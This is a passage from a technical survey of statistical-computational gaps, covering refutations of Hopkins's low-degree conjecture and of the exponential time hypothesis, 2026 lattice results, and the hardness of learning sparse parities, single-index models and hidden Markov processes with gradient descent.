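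The method depends on those digits. With n = 100 and coefficients of typical size 1, about 10²⁶ sign patterns give a sum within 0.001 of zero, so even a small error in the coefficients makes v impossible to identify from this equation. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) notes that lattice methods and Gaussian elimination both fail under an amount of random noise that shrinks to zero as n grows.

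### A barrier at the wrong clique size

The overlap gap property has also failed as a predictor of hardness in planted clique, and noise doesn't explain that failure. David Gamarnik and Ilias Zadik studied how dense a set of vertices can be if it contains a given number of clique members. If k is the size of the clique, a random set of k vertices contains about k²/n clique members. A search for the densest set of that size favors well-connected vertices, so each chosen vertex ends up with roughly √k more edges inside the set than an average vertex would have, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the set already contains z clique members, another clique member has edges to all of them instead of half, a gain of z/2.

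Adding clique members therefore helps the search only when z is above about √k. The starting value of z, k²/n, exceeds √k only if k is above n^(2/3), so the search meets a barrier for smaller cliques. In a graph of a million vertices, n^(2/3) is 10,000. A clique of 3,000 contributes about nine members to a random set, and these give a further member four or five extra edges, compared with about 55 from selection. Yet message passing finds cliques of little more than 600 in a graph of this size.

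The n^(2/3) barrier comes from searching only sets the size of the clique, and it drops if the search may use larger sets. A random set of K vertices contains kK/n clique members, which exceeds √K once k is above n/√K. As K approaches n, the required k falls to √n, the correct threshold.

### Hopkins's conjecture and its conditions

Hopkins's 2018 conjecture was an attempt to exclude such exceptions by stating when low-degree predictions should be reliable. For graphs, it has these conditions:

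- Without a planted structure, every pair of vertices is an independent fair coin toss.
- Relabelling the vertices does not change the probability of a planted graph.
- The low-degree advantage, which measures how well low-degree polynomials separate planted data from noise, stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c) for some c > 0.

The conjecture was that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish the planted graph from pure noise once each pair has been replaced, with some fixed probability ε > 0, by a fresh coin toss.

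The noise rules out Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction. Error-correcting codes are the reason for requiring symmetry. A code is a collection of long bit strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in so many places that a decoder can repair a damaged one. In some codes, any small set of positions in a random codeword looks exactly like coin tosses, so the low-degree advantage is zero. A decoder can still tell the two apart, because a damaged codeword lies close to the code and a string of coin tosses almost never does. Justin Holmgren and Wein pointed out in 2021 that such codes would refute the conjecture if it had no symmetry condition. Decoders normally rely on the position of each bit, and shuffling the vertices seemed to remove that information.

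For about seven years, nobody found a counterexample that met all the conditions, either to this form or to the broader one that links degree D to a running time of about n^D.

### A code that survives shuffling

Buhai and colleagues refuted the broader form with a code based on polynomials. They use a random polynomial of degree d over a finite field. Any d of its values look random, but d + 1 determine all the rest. In their planted graph, the edges from each ordinary vertex to a small group of about log n special vertices encode, in binary, a point and the polynomial's value there. Randomly shuffling the vertices then hides the special ones.

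Every set of up to about n^(1−O(ε)) edges is distributed exactly like coin tosses, so the broader conjecture implies a running time not far from exponential. But an algorithm can try every ordered choice of about log n vertices as the special group. For each choice, it reads off the points and values and runs a list decoder, which looks for polynomials that agree with enough of them. Random data almost never fit such a polynomial. Noise damages most of the points when n is large, but the undamaged share, about 1/n^(O(ε)), is enough for the decoder.

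The search over special vertices takes quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)). This contradicts the broader conjecture but leaves open whether a polynomial-time test exists. For rectangular tables, whose rows and columns cannot be exchanged, the same idea gives a polynomial-time test.

In the same paper, Buhai and colleagues give an example that does not involve codes. They constructed two kinds of random matrix that polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) cannot distinguish, although the largest eigenvalue separates them even after some noise is added. Computing the largest eigenvalue by power iteration is a low-degree method only when that eigenvalue is clearly separated from the others. The example lies outside Hopkins's conjecture because the pure-noise matrix does not have independent entries, but many published predictions also concern such noise.

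Low-degree predictions also fail outside those conditions for some problems that are more natural. In one, a label passes down the branches of a tree, sometimes changing at random on the way, and the task is to infer the original label from the leaves. Belief propagation, a fast algorithm, uses all the information the leaves contain about the original label, but low-degree polynomials fail over part of the range where it works.

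### The rank test

In July 2026 Mao refuted the polynomial-time form. In the simplest case of his construction, each vertex has a hidden string whose length is a constant times log n. Polynomials of degree at most three, with arithmetic modulo 2, expand this string into a vector of about (log n)³ bits. For every pair of vertices, the same random table of coin tosses selects which products of a bit from one vertex's vector and a bit from the other's to add. The pair has an edge if the sum is 1 modulo 2. Mao chose the strings so that no small group of vectors is linearly dependent, so the edges in any set of up to a small constant times (log n)² vertex pairs are independent coin tosses. The low-degree advantage up to that degree is therefore exactly zero.

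His test for this structure works as follows.

1. Pick a constant times log n vertices as anchors, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the others, write a column of 0s and 1s that records its edges to the anchors.
3. Extend each column with the products of its entries, taken up to s at a time, where s is a smaller multiple of log n.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether the extended columns are linearly dependent, and answer "planted" if they are.

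In a random graph, the √n columns are almost always linearly independent. In a planted graph, a vertex's edge to an anchor is a polynomial of degree at most three in the vertex's hidden bits, so a product of s such edges is a polynomial of degree at most 3s. With a suitable choice of constants, all these polynomials are linear combinations of far fewer than √n basic ones, so the columns are linearly dependent.

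The test tolerates noise because each column starts with so few entries. With 60 anchors and 1% of the pairs replaced, about 55% of the columns are untouched. There are still too many untouched columns for them to be independent, and changes to the others can't remove that dependence. In the parity equations, by contrast, a useful combination contains thousands of answers, and noise in any of them can spoil it. Mao proved that the test works up to some small constant noise rate, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

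The first version of the test ran in polynomial time, and a later one runs in time linear in the size of the graph. Mao also described a variant that reads only a tiny part of the graph. OpenAI's models contributed to the proof. According to GPT 5.4, Mao's original approach could not be both symmetric and efficiently decodable, but discussions with GPT 5.6 led to the final construction, and GPT 6 helped reduce the running time.

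Data can therefore pass every randomness test that counts small patterns, even though an algorithm suited to their hidden algebraic structure can solve the problem easily. Cryptographers had already seen this in some variants of the McEliece encryption scheme, which disguises an error-correcting code as a random one. Multiplying codewords together distinguishes the disguised code from a random one, because the products span a smaller space than they would for a random code.

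### What the counterexamples leave standing

None of the counterexamples gives a faster algorithm for planted clique or sparse PCA. Buhai and colleagues still accept a vanishing advantage as evidence of hardness, though they call for more care in using it. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can detect through noise, but nobody has found a natural condition that does this. Until someone does, judging whether a new problem is more like planted clique or a disguised code is partly a matter of taste.

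Hopkins's conjecture never fully covered the two standard cases, planted clique and sparse PCA. It concerns planted structures that survive noise, and noise destroys a clique. If noise randomly resets 1% of the pairs in a clique of 100 vertices, about 25 of its 4,950 edges disappear. An exact algebraic method for finding intact cliques would therefore have been compatible with the conjecture, although three decades of work have not produced one. Sparse PCA does not quite fit the conjecture's symmetry condition, because samples and coordinates are not interchangeable with each other.

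### The exponential time hypothesis after October 2026

Other gaps rest on assumptions from complexity theory and cryptography. AI systems overturned one of these, the exponential time hypothesis, in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses with three variables each. As stated in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the formula.

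The algorithm that refutes the hypothesis takes time 2^(O(n/√log n)) when the number of clauses is proportional to n. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extended the same saving to simulating any machine that guesses a solution and checks it. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary 18-page proof of the refutation (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

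For a million variables, √log₂ n is only about 4.5, and the constants hidden in the bound cancel this saving at any practical size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines a related task, counting the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses for every j. Even with its improvements, the proven bound beats the best earlier methods only for formulas with more than about 2^1016 clauses. The saving is also easily lost when another problem is encoded for the algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the saving carries over to finding large independent sets, but that there is no evident way to extend it to problems whose solution must be connected. The natural encoding of connectedness uses about n log n variables, which adds more running time than the new algorithm saves.

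Among the gaps in this literature, the one directly undermined is the exponential-time version of Blanc and colleagues' theorem. A slightly weaker assumption would restore most of it. The weak exponential time hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proved it equivalent to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They consider the weak hypothesis still plausible. If it also holds for randomised algorithms, Blanc and colleagues' argument implies that n^(1−ε) examples are too few for any fast learner.

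### Lattice problems after November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. An internal version of its Claude model found the results, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, in which a few vectors generate the rest by a fixed algebraic rule. This structure makes encryption more efficient, and the best practical attacks had essentially ignored it, as *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains. The new algorithm exploits the structure and runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), for a fixed number of structured blocks of size n.

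Deployed encryption remains secure against this attack because its blocks are small. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic found no better classical attack on mainstream lattice encryption and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the release strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards the release as a whole as meaningful evidence for their security.

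The lattice-based gaps in statistics, including those for mixtures of Gaussians, rest on the hardness of unstructured lattice problems or ordinary learning with errors, so they do not depend on the assumption that the quantum algorithm weakens. Classical attacks that use the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis do not rule out these gaps either. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, gives a slightly subexponential-time attack on structured problems with small errors, provided that a theorem from the refutation papers holds. Any such attack is compatible with the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

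An earlier result, Hu (2026), *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, does concern the unstructured problem. It solves learning with errors in subexponential time, 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)), when the modulus is a power of n and the errors are smaller than any fixed power of n, or when the errors are a power of n and the modulus is larger than any such power. This matters for the claim that mixtures of only about log n Gaussians are hard, because that claim needs more than polynomial-time hardness. The algorithm does not cover the case in which errors and modulus are both powers of n, and it does not contradict the assumption that the problem takes time 2^(n^c) for a fixed c below 1.

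| Gap or hardness result | Assumption | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted clique; sparse PCA by reduction | Planted clique conjecture | No known algorithm contradicts it |
| Learners that must break a cipher or pseudorandom function | Cryptographic hardness | Not affected by either development |
| Basic gap of Blanc and colleagues | No fast randomised algorithm for NP-hard problems | Open |
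| Their exponential-time version | Exponential time hypothesis, with randomised algorithms | Assumption false |
| Their versions of intermediate strength | 3-SAT takes time 2^(n^c), even with randomised algorithms | Open for every fixed c below 1 |
| Mixtures of n^ε Gaussians | Learning with errors takes more than polynomial time | Not affected |
| Mixtures of about log n Gaussians | Learning with errors takes exponential time | False in Hu's two settings; open when errors and modulus are powers of n |

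Even a saving like the new one for 3-SAT would not bring exhaustive search for a planted clique down to polynomial time. The search has to identify about 2 log₂ n vertices, which takes on the order of (log n)² bits. Dividing that number by the square root of its logarithm still leaves an exponent that grows faster than log n, which is too fast for polynomial time.

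## Gaps when a rule is learned from examples

In learning from examples, the hidden structure is the rule that connects each input to its correct answer, or label. Some of the gaps in these problems limit gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

### Sparse parity

Suppose every input is a string of 1,000 random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones among six particular bits is odd or even. Such a rule is called a sparse parity, and the task is to find the six bits. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of six, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 51 labels. A wrong set gives the correct label for exactly half of all possible inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is about 0.1%.

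In the lamp example, each deciding switch agreed with the lamp more than half the time, so a learner could find the switches one by one. In a parity, even five of the six relevant bits together carry no information about the label, because the sixth is equally likely to reverse it. A guess with five correct bits therefore fits the data no better than a guess with none.

Exhaustive search at a billion sets per second would take 16 days. A faster method lists the parities of all 166,167,000 possible trios of bits on the 60 examples, then uses a lookup table to find two trios whose parities add up to the labels. With six relevant bits out of 1,000, this takes minutes on a modern computer. With 20 relevant bits, about 140 examples still contain enough information to identify the rule, but the table would need 2.6 × 10²³ entries.

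Gaussian elimination avoids the search. Each bit gets an unknown that is 1 if the bit is relevant and 0 if not, which makes every example a linear equation modulo 2. About 1,010 examples almost always determine all 1,000 unknowns, and solving the equations takes about a billion steps, however many bits are relevant. But elimination doesn't exploit the fact that few bits are relevant, so it needs about n examples, while a search with unlimited computation could succeed with on the order of k log n. For k = log n, no known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with far fewer than n examples, even if every label is correct (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2024, *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*). If k stays fixed as n grows, exhaustive search takes polynomial time, so there is formally no gap.

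### Parity with wrong labels

If 10% of the labels are wrong, unlimited search needs only somewhat more data. The right set of six bits still predicts 90% of the labels, and with about 180 examples it is the best-fitting set at least 99% of the time.

Elimination needs about 1,000 examples that are all correct. One can keep drawing random sets of that size until one has no errors, but at an error rate of 10%, this happens only about once in 10⁴⁶ tries. At 1%, it happens about once in 23,000.

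Chen and colleagues used sparsity to reduce the computation needed when the error rate is low. If a share η of the labels is wrong, their method draws about k/η of the input bits at random and runs elimination on them alone. An attempt succeeds if the drawn bits include all the relevant ones and the examples used are all labelled correctly. With k = 6 and η = 1%, the method draws 600 of the 1,000 bits. These include all six relevant bits about 5% of the time, and 600 examples are all correct about once in 400 tries, so about one attempt in 9,000 succeeds. Each attempt also takes about a fifth of the computation that elimination on all 1,000 bits would.

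For a constant error rate, Gregory Valiant found the first method substantially faster than exhaustive search in 2015. Later work used fast matrix multiplication to reduce the time to at most about (n/k)^(0.8k). The table ignores constant factors.

| Method | Wrong labels | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Any constant share below half | k log(n/k) | (n/k)^k |
| Matching two halves | None | k log(n/k) | (n/k)^(k/2) |
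| Elimination | None | n | n³ |
| Repeated elimination | Share η | At least n | About e^(ηn) |
| Elimination on random subsets | Share η | k/η + k log(n/k) | (ηn/k)^k |
| Matrix multiplication | Constant share | About k, up to logarithms | At most (n/k)^(0.8k) |

Every method in the table that exploits sparsity has an exponent proportional to k. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states that no known algorithm improves on this when labels are noisy, even with an unlimited number of examples. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) lists finding a polynomial-time algorithm for any k that grows with n, or proving that none exists, as a major open problem. With clean labels, by contrast, about n examples close the gap.

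### Gradient descent as a sequence of averages

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units, using adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent starts from initial weights, often random, and repeatedly adjusts them. At each step it calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the network's errors, averaged over a batch of examples. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

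Each of these averages answers a statistical query, since it is the mean of a quantity calculated from one example at a time. For parity, such answers give very little information. Different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so if a query's values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. A query accurate to within τ can therefore test for at most 1/τ² parities, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

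Suppose a network with a million weights learns the parity of six bits out of 1,000 from batches of a million examples. Each step makes a million queries, one per weight, and each query returns an average over the batch that is accurate to about 0.001. A query can therefore test for at most a million of the 1.4 × 10¹⁵ candidates, so covering them all takes at least 1.4 billion queries, or 1,400 steps. With a new batch at every step, that requires at least 1.4 billion examples, compared with 60 for exhaustive search. The network is likely to need many more steps and examples, because nothing ensures that its queries cover the candidates efficiently.

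*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) describes two weaknesses in this argument. The argument lets an adversary choose the errors in the averages, whereas errors in real training are random. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which does not explain why networks fail on a particular one, such as the parity of all the input bits. Shoshani and Shamir avoid both weaknesses in a proof for a standard network with one hidden layer, random starting weights and random noise added at each step. For any fixed parity of k bits, the gradients are almost always exponentially small in k, so the weights drift nearly at random, and useful learning takes exponentially many steps. Because of large constants, the proof applies only to parities of at least hundreds of bits.

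The network in their theorem is large enough for the task, since k + 1 hidden units can represent the parity exactly. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) makes a similar comparison for sparse parities. A network whose width is proportional to k can represent the rule once the relevant bits are known, but learning it from noisy gradients requires a number of distinct units that grows as a power of n.

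### Networks built to imitate any learner

These limits do not apply to every network trained by gradient descent. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that gradient descent can learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, given a specially designed network and starting weights. The design does not depend on the rule to be learned. Training on one example at a time makes the network carry out the steps of the polynomial-time algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, even with a little noise in the gradients.

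What gradient descent can learn depends heavily on the batch size. If each step uses one example, the gradient can pass the whole example to the network, but with very large batches it contains only averages. Abbe and Sandon showed that noisy gradient descent with such batches fails to learn parities when k grows with n, whatever the starting weights.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that the limit depends on batch size and numerical precision together. In a batch of b examples, each example contributes about 1/b to the average gradient. If the arithmetic error is below 1/(8b), a suitably designed network can recover individual examples and imitate any learner. For a batch of 1,000, that takes about 13 bits of precision. If rounding errors are well above the average's random error of about 1/√b, the average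 provides no more usable information than a statistical query would.

So how hard parity is for gradient descent depends on the network's design as well as on the method. Shoshani and Shamir regard the universal networks as contrived, and nobody would use one in practice, since it would be simpler to run the other algorithm directly. But because these networks exist, a proof that gradient descent fails must specify the kind of network, the starting weights, and the noise or precision.

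### Hidden progress during a flat loss curve

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed experimentally that ordinary networks can learn small sparse parities in a number of steps not far from the statistical query limit. The researchers trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. They used three loss functions, three ways of choosing the starting weights and batches of 1 to 1,024 new examples. In every combination, with at least one step size, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on test examples within 100,000 steps. The largest of these problems has only 27,405 candidate sets of relevant bits, so exhaustive search would have been much faster.

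In most runs, the loss stayed almost flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Training did not seem to be a random search, though this pattern could suggest one. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but in a million repeated runs none finished much sooner than usual. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights rather than on which examples the network received. Networks still learned when some labels were wrong, so they were not using Gaussian elimination.

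Barak and colleagues explained the progress by calculating the first gradient for a simple unit that compares the sum of its inputs with zero. The average gradient for a relevant bit's weight depends on how strongly the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits correlates with the majority of all the bits. For an irrelevant bit, it depends on a parity of k + 1 bits, which correlates more weakly with the majority. With 31 bits, four of them relevant, the average gradients are 0.0025 in size for a relevant bit and 0.0003 for an irrelevant one. After enough steps, this small difference makes the weights of the relevant bits stand out.

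For six relevant bits out of 1,001, the larger average is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so detecting it would take hundreds of trillions of examples. Even in the experiments, the number of steps rose faster at larger n than expected from the small cases.

The loss stays flat because the relevant weights influence predictions only after they outgrow the combined effect of the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues proved this for an idealised network that splits the input into k groups with one relevant bit each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. With k = 3, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 1, they follow 1/(1 − t) and become infinite at t = 1. The irrelevant weights do not change. With 10,000 bits in each group, the relevant weights have to reach about 35 before the error rate falls from 50% to 49%, which takes 97%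 of the time until t = 1.

Later work reduced the data that gradient methods need to learn larger parities. Barak and colleagues' theorem for standard networks uses about n^(k+1) examples. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) reduced this to about n^(k−1) by using only the sign of each gradient and ignoring gradients close to zero. The total number of queries then matches the statistical query lower bound of order n^k, up to logarithmic factors, when k is constant. Kou and colleagues also discuss a method by Taiji Suzuki and others that needs only about n examples, but its network size and running time are exponential in n. Like exhaustive search, it saves data by using more computation.

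Wider networks gave little speed-up in the 2022 experiments. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) found in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that width can greatly reduce the data needed if each unit starts with connections to only a few inputs. Some units are then connected to all the relevant bits by chance, and they receive fewer irrelevant bits. With 60 random connections per unit and six relevant bits out of 1,000, about one unit in 27 million is connected to all six. A network wide enough to contain such a unit would need roughly a million times fewer examples, according to their formula.

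Hidden progress occurs in tasks other than parity. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add neighbouring numbers in a list. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each output depends on each input. While the loss was flat, attention was already shifting towards the correct inputs. Multiplying the attention on those inputs by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged it. Gopalani and Hu also observed two side effects of the plateau, repetitive output and nearly identical internal representations, early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo. These side effects alone do not show that those models were making hidden progress.

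### Single-index models

Parities are an extreme case, because partial knowledge of the relevant bits is useless. The difficulty can vary in single-index models. Each input x is a list of n independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on x only through its projection z onto one hidden direction w, possibly with noise. If the function connecting z to the label is known, exhaustive search over directions finds w from about n examples, ignoring constant factors.

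The difficulty for gradient descent depends on the information exponent ℓ, which Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath introduced. It is the lowest degree of any mean-zero polynomial in z that is correlated with the label. The exponent is 1 if the label is z. It is 2 if the label is z², which is uncorrelated with z but correlated with z² − 1. It is 3 if the label is z³ − 3z, which is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree.

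Training starts with a random direction, whose overlap with w is typically about 1/√n. The gradient pulls this direction towards w with a strength proportional to the overlap raised to the power ℓ − 1. With n = 10,000 and ℓ = 3, the overlap is 0.01 and the pull is only 0.0001. The steps have to be very small, or random errors would destroy the initial overlap before it could grow. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved that gradient descent that uses each example once needs about n^(ℓ−1) examples when ℓ is at least 3, up to logarithmic factors. Smoothing the loss, among other more sophisticated methods, reduces this to n^(ℓ/2). No efficient method can do better if it uses labels only through their correlations with functions of the input. Gradient descent with squared error uses labels this way when it uses each example once.

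Transforming the labels can make the problem much easier. If the label is z³ − 3z, for example, it is above 2 only when z is above 2. A learner can therefore average just the inputs with labels above 2, about 2.3% of them. With n = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, this average has a correlation of about 0.93 with w. One-pass gradient descent would need about n² examples, or a million, ignoring constant factors.

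The generative exponent g is the lowest information exponent that can be reached by transforming the label. For z³ − 3z it is 1, although ℓ is 3. If the label is z multiplied by independent Gaussian noise, its average is zero for every z, so no polynomial is correlated with it and ℓ is infinite. The squared label, however, is larger on average when z is further from zero, so g is 2. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) introduced this exponent in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*. They showed that when g is at least 2, about n^(g/2) examples are enough for a fast algorithm. They also proved that efficient statistical query algorithms need that many, and found the same threshold for low-degree tests. So there is evidence for a gap whenever g is above 2, and smooth functions exist with every value of g.

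The table shows the number of examples for n = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Exponent | Unlimited search | One-pass gradient descent, if ℓ has this value | Best known fast method, if g has this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10⁹ | 1,000,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁹ |

Gradient descent can also benefit from a lower generative exponent if it reuses examples. The second time it uses an example, the gradient depends on how that example has already changed the weights, so it is no longer simply proportional to the label, which has an effect similar to transforming the label. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) shows that a gradient-based method for neural networks can match the statistical query limit. If w has only k non-zero coordinates, with k well below √n,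 the method needs about k^g examples instead of n^(g/2). For g = 2 that is k², the same dependence on k as in sparse PCA.

### Several hidden directions

Many rules depend on more than one direction. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extended the generative exponent to any fixed number of hidden directions. Their algorithm finds the directions in stages. Once it has found one, it treats the projection onto that direction as part of the label, which can make the next direction easier to find. For example, if the label is z₁ + z₁z₂, the first direction is correlated with the label, and z₁ and the label together determine z₂. The number of examples needed depends on the hardest stage. If that stage has exponent g, about n^(g/2) examples are enough when g is at least 2, and low-degree tests fail with substantially fewer.

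The sign of the product z₁z₂…z_r is a Gaussian version of parity. No proper subset of the directions is informative, so there is only one stage, with exponent r. For six directions and n = 1,000, the algorithm needs about a billion examples, while a search with unlimited computation needs only on the order of 1,000. But Damian and colleagues showed that the exponent is at most 2 for a large family of ordinary neural networks, including deep ones built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. If such a network generates the labels and depends on a fixed number of directions, a fast algorithm can find those directions from about n examples, and any gap is at most a constant factor.

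That constant can become very large when labels are noisy. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong noise can create a large gap even when the generative exponent predicts none. The same mechanism can create a large gap for rules that combine the outputs of many hidden units, at the point where a learner has to identify the individual units rather than only their combined effect.

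## Gaps when the next item in a sequence is predicted

A learner can train on text without separate labels by predicting each word from the words before it, which is mainly how language models learn. The hidden structure is then the process that produces the sequence, and it can contain the same hard problems as a rule learned from labeled examples.

### A parity hidden in a sequence

A hidden Markov model is a process with n hidden states. At each step it moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a visible symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

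*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) showed that a close relative, the probabilistic finite automaton, can produce examples of noisy parity. Suppose the automaton emits 1,000 random bits and then one final bit. Its states form two parallel tracks. It switches tracks whenever it emits a 1 at a position in a hidden subset, so the current track records whether the number of ones in the subset so far is odd or even. The final bit gives the track, but is wrong 10% of the time.

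This automaton needs only about 2,000 states, and 2,500 strings contain enough information to identify the subset. But the fastest general method for noisy parity on b bits takes about 2^(b/log b) steps, or roughly 10³⁰ for 1,000 bits, ignoring constants.

The result concerns learners that must produce an evaluator, which calculates the probability of any given string. Comparing its probabilities for the same 1,000 bits followed by 0 and by 1 would reveal the parity. A generator, which only has to produce new strings with the right frequencies, could be easier to learn. Kearns and colleagues proved that learning a generator can also be hard, but only for a much richer class of processes, using pseudorandom functions. A language model is both a generator and an evaluator, since multiplying the probabilities it assigns to successive symbols gives the probability of the whole string.

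Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, noted that four hidden states are enough for noisy parity if the transition probabilities can differ from position to position. The state consists of the latest bit and the running parity. Only the running parity affects what follows, so two states that differ only in the latest bit have the same transition probabilities, and the transition matrix therefore has determinant zero.

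They also gave a polynomial-time learning algorithm for models whose matrices all have determinants not too close to zero, if no state is too rare. It uses the joint frequencies of three visible symbols at a time. With a parity of many bits, any three symbols look like independent coin tosses, so those frequencies are useless. The algorithm also needs as many visible symbols as hidden states, and Mossel and Roch point out that many applications don't meet this condition.

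Extra information about each position in a string does not necessarily make learning easier. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) studied finite automata, which accept some strings and reject others. The learner receives accepted strings, with labels showing whether each prefix of these strings is itself accepted and which next symbols could lead to an accepted string. The paper constructs automata for which almost all of these labels are uninformative, so learning remains hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

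### Predicting from recent symbols

A learner may be able to predict well on average without identifying the process. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, measured error as the average number of extra bits per symbol that a predictor's forecasts cost, compared with an ideal predictor that knows the process and the entire past. Suppose that past and future share I bits of information, meaning that knowing the past shortens the best description of the future by I bits on average. Then a predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols, and knows how often each symbol follows each window of that length, has an average error of at most

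I / ℓ.

The proof divides the sequence into blocks of ℓ symbols and considers a predictor that discards all earlier symbols at the start of each block. Its total extra loss over a block equals the information that the block shares with the discarded past. This is at most I, so the average extra loss per symbol is at most I/ℓ. A predictor that always uses the last ℓ symbols has at least as much information at every step, so it does no worse. Intuitively, whenever lacking the past makes a prediction worse, the next symbol reveals something about that past, and there are only I bits to reveal.

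In a hidden Markov model, the past affects the future only through the current state. With 1,024 states, the mutual information I between past and future is therefore at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so a window of 100 symbols is enough to keep the average error to 0.1 bits. This holds even if symbols remain dependent however far apart they are. For example, if the model endlessly repeats a fixed sequence of 1,024 random bits, the last 20 bits identify the position in the cycle about 99.9% of the time.

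The cycle is also easy to learn, because only 1,024 different windows occur. In general, a learner that simply counts what follows each window may need to see a huge number of windows. The table gives the number of possible windows for a model with 1,024 states.

| Average error, in bits | Window length | Possible windows, 2 symbols | Possible windows, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10⁶ | 10⁶⁰ |
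| 0.1 | 100 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ |
| 0.05 | 200 | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁶⁰⁰ |

A model with n states and d symbols has only about n² + nd adjustable probabilities, or one to two million in these examples. A learner with unlimited computation can predict accurately, to within a fixed error, from a number of observations of that order.

A predictor sometimes needs a long window, even with unlimited computation. Suppose a process emits 90 random bits, repeats the first 10, and starts again with new ones. Past and future share at most 10 bits of information, but a predictor that sees fewer than 90 symbols has to guess every repeated bit. It loses 10 bits in every 100 symbols, an average error of 0.1 bits per symbol.

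Sharan and colleagues also gave evidence that fast learners need such large amounts of data. In their construction, each symbol of a large alphabet stands for one of many hidden bits or for its opposite. The process emits a run of random symbols, then several parities, some of them wrong, of the bits those symbols stand for. Predicting the parities amounts to solving noisy parity equations with many unknowns each. These are harder than the equations with three unknowns on which low-degree tests fail. If the usual conjecture about such equations is true, a fast learner needs d^(c·log n/ε) observations to reach average error ε, for some constant c > 0. Counting windows needs the same number, up to the constant in the exponent.

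This result applies when the alphabet is large. For two symbols and a fixed error, the number of windows is only a fixed power of the number of states, such as n¹⁰ for an error of 0.1. This is polynomial, but far more than the roughly n² observations that unlimited search needs. Sharan and colleagues based their lower bound for small alphabets on noisy parity with about log n/ε bits. Noisy parity can be solved somewhat faster than by exhaustive search, so this bound is slightly lower than what counting windows requires.

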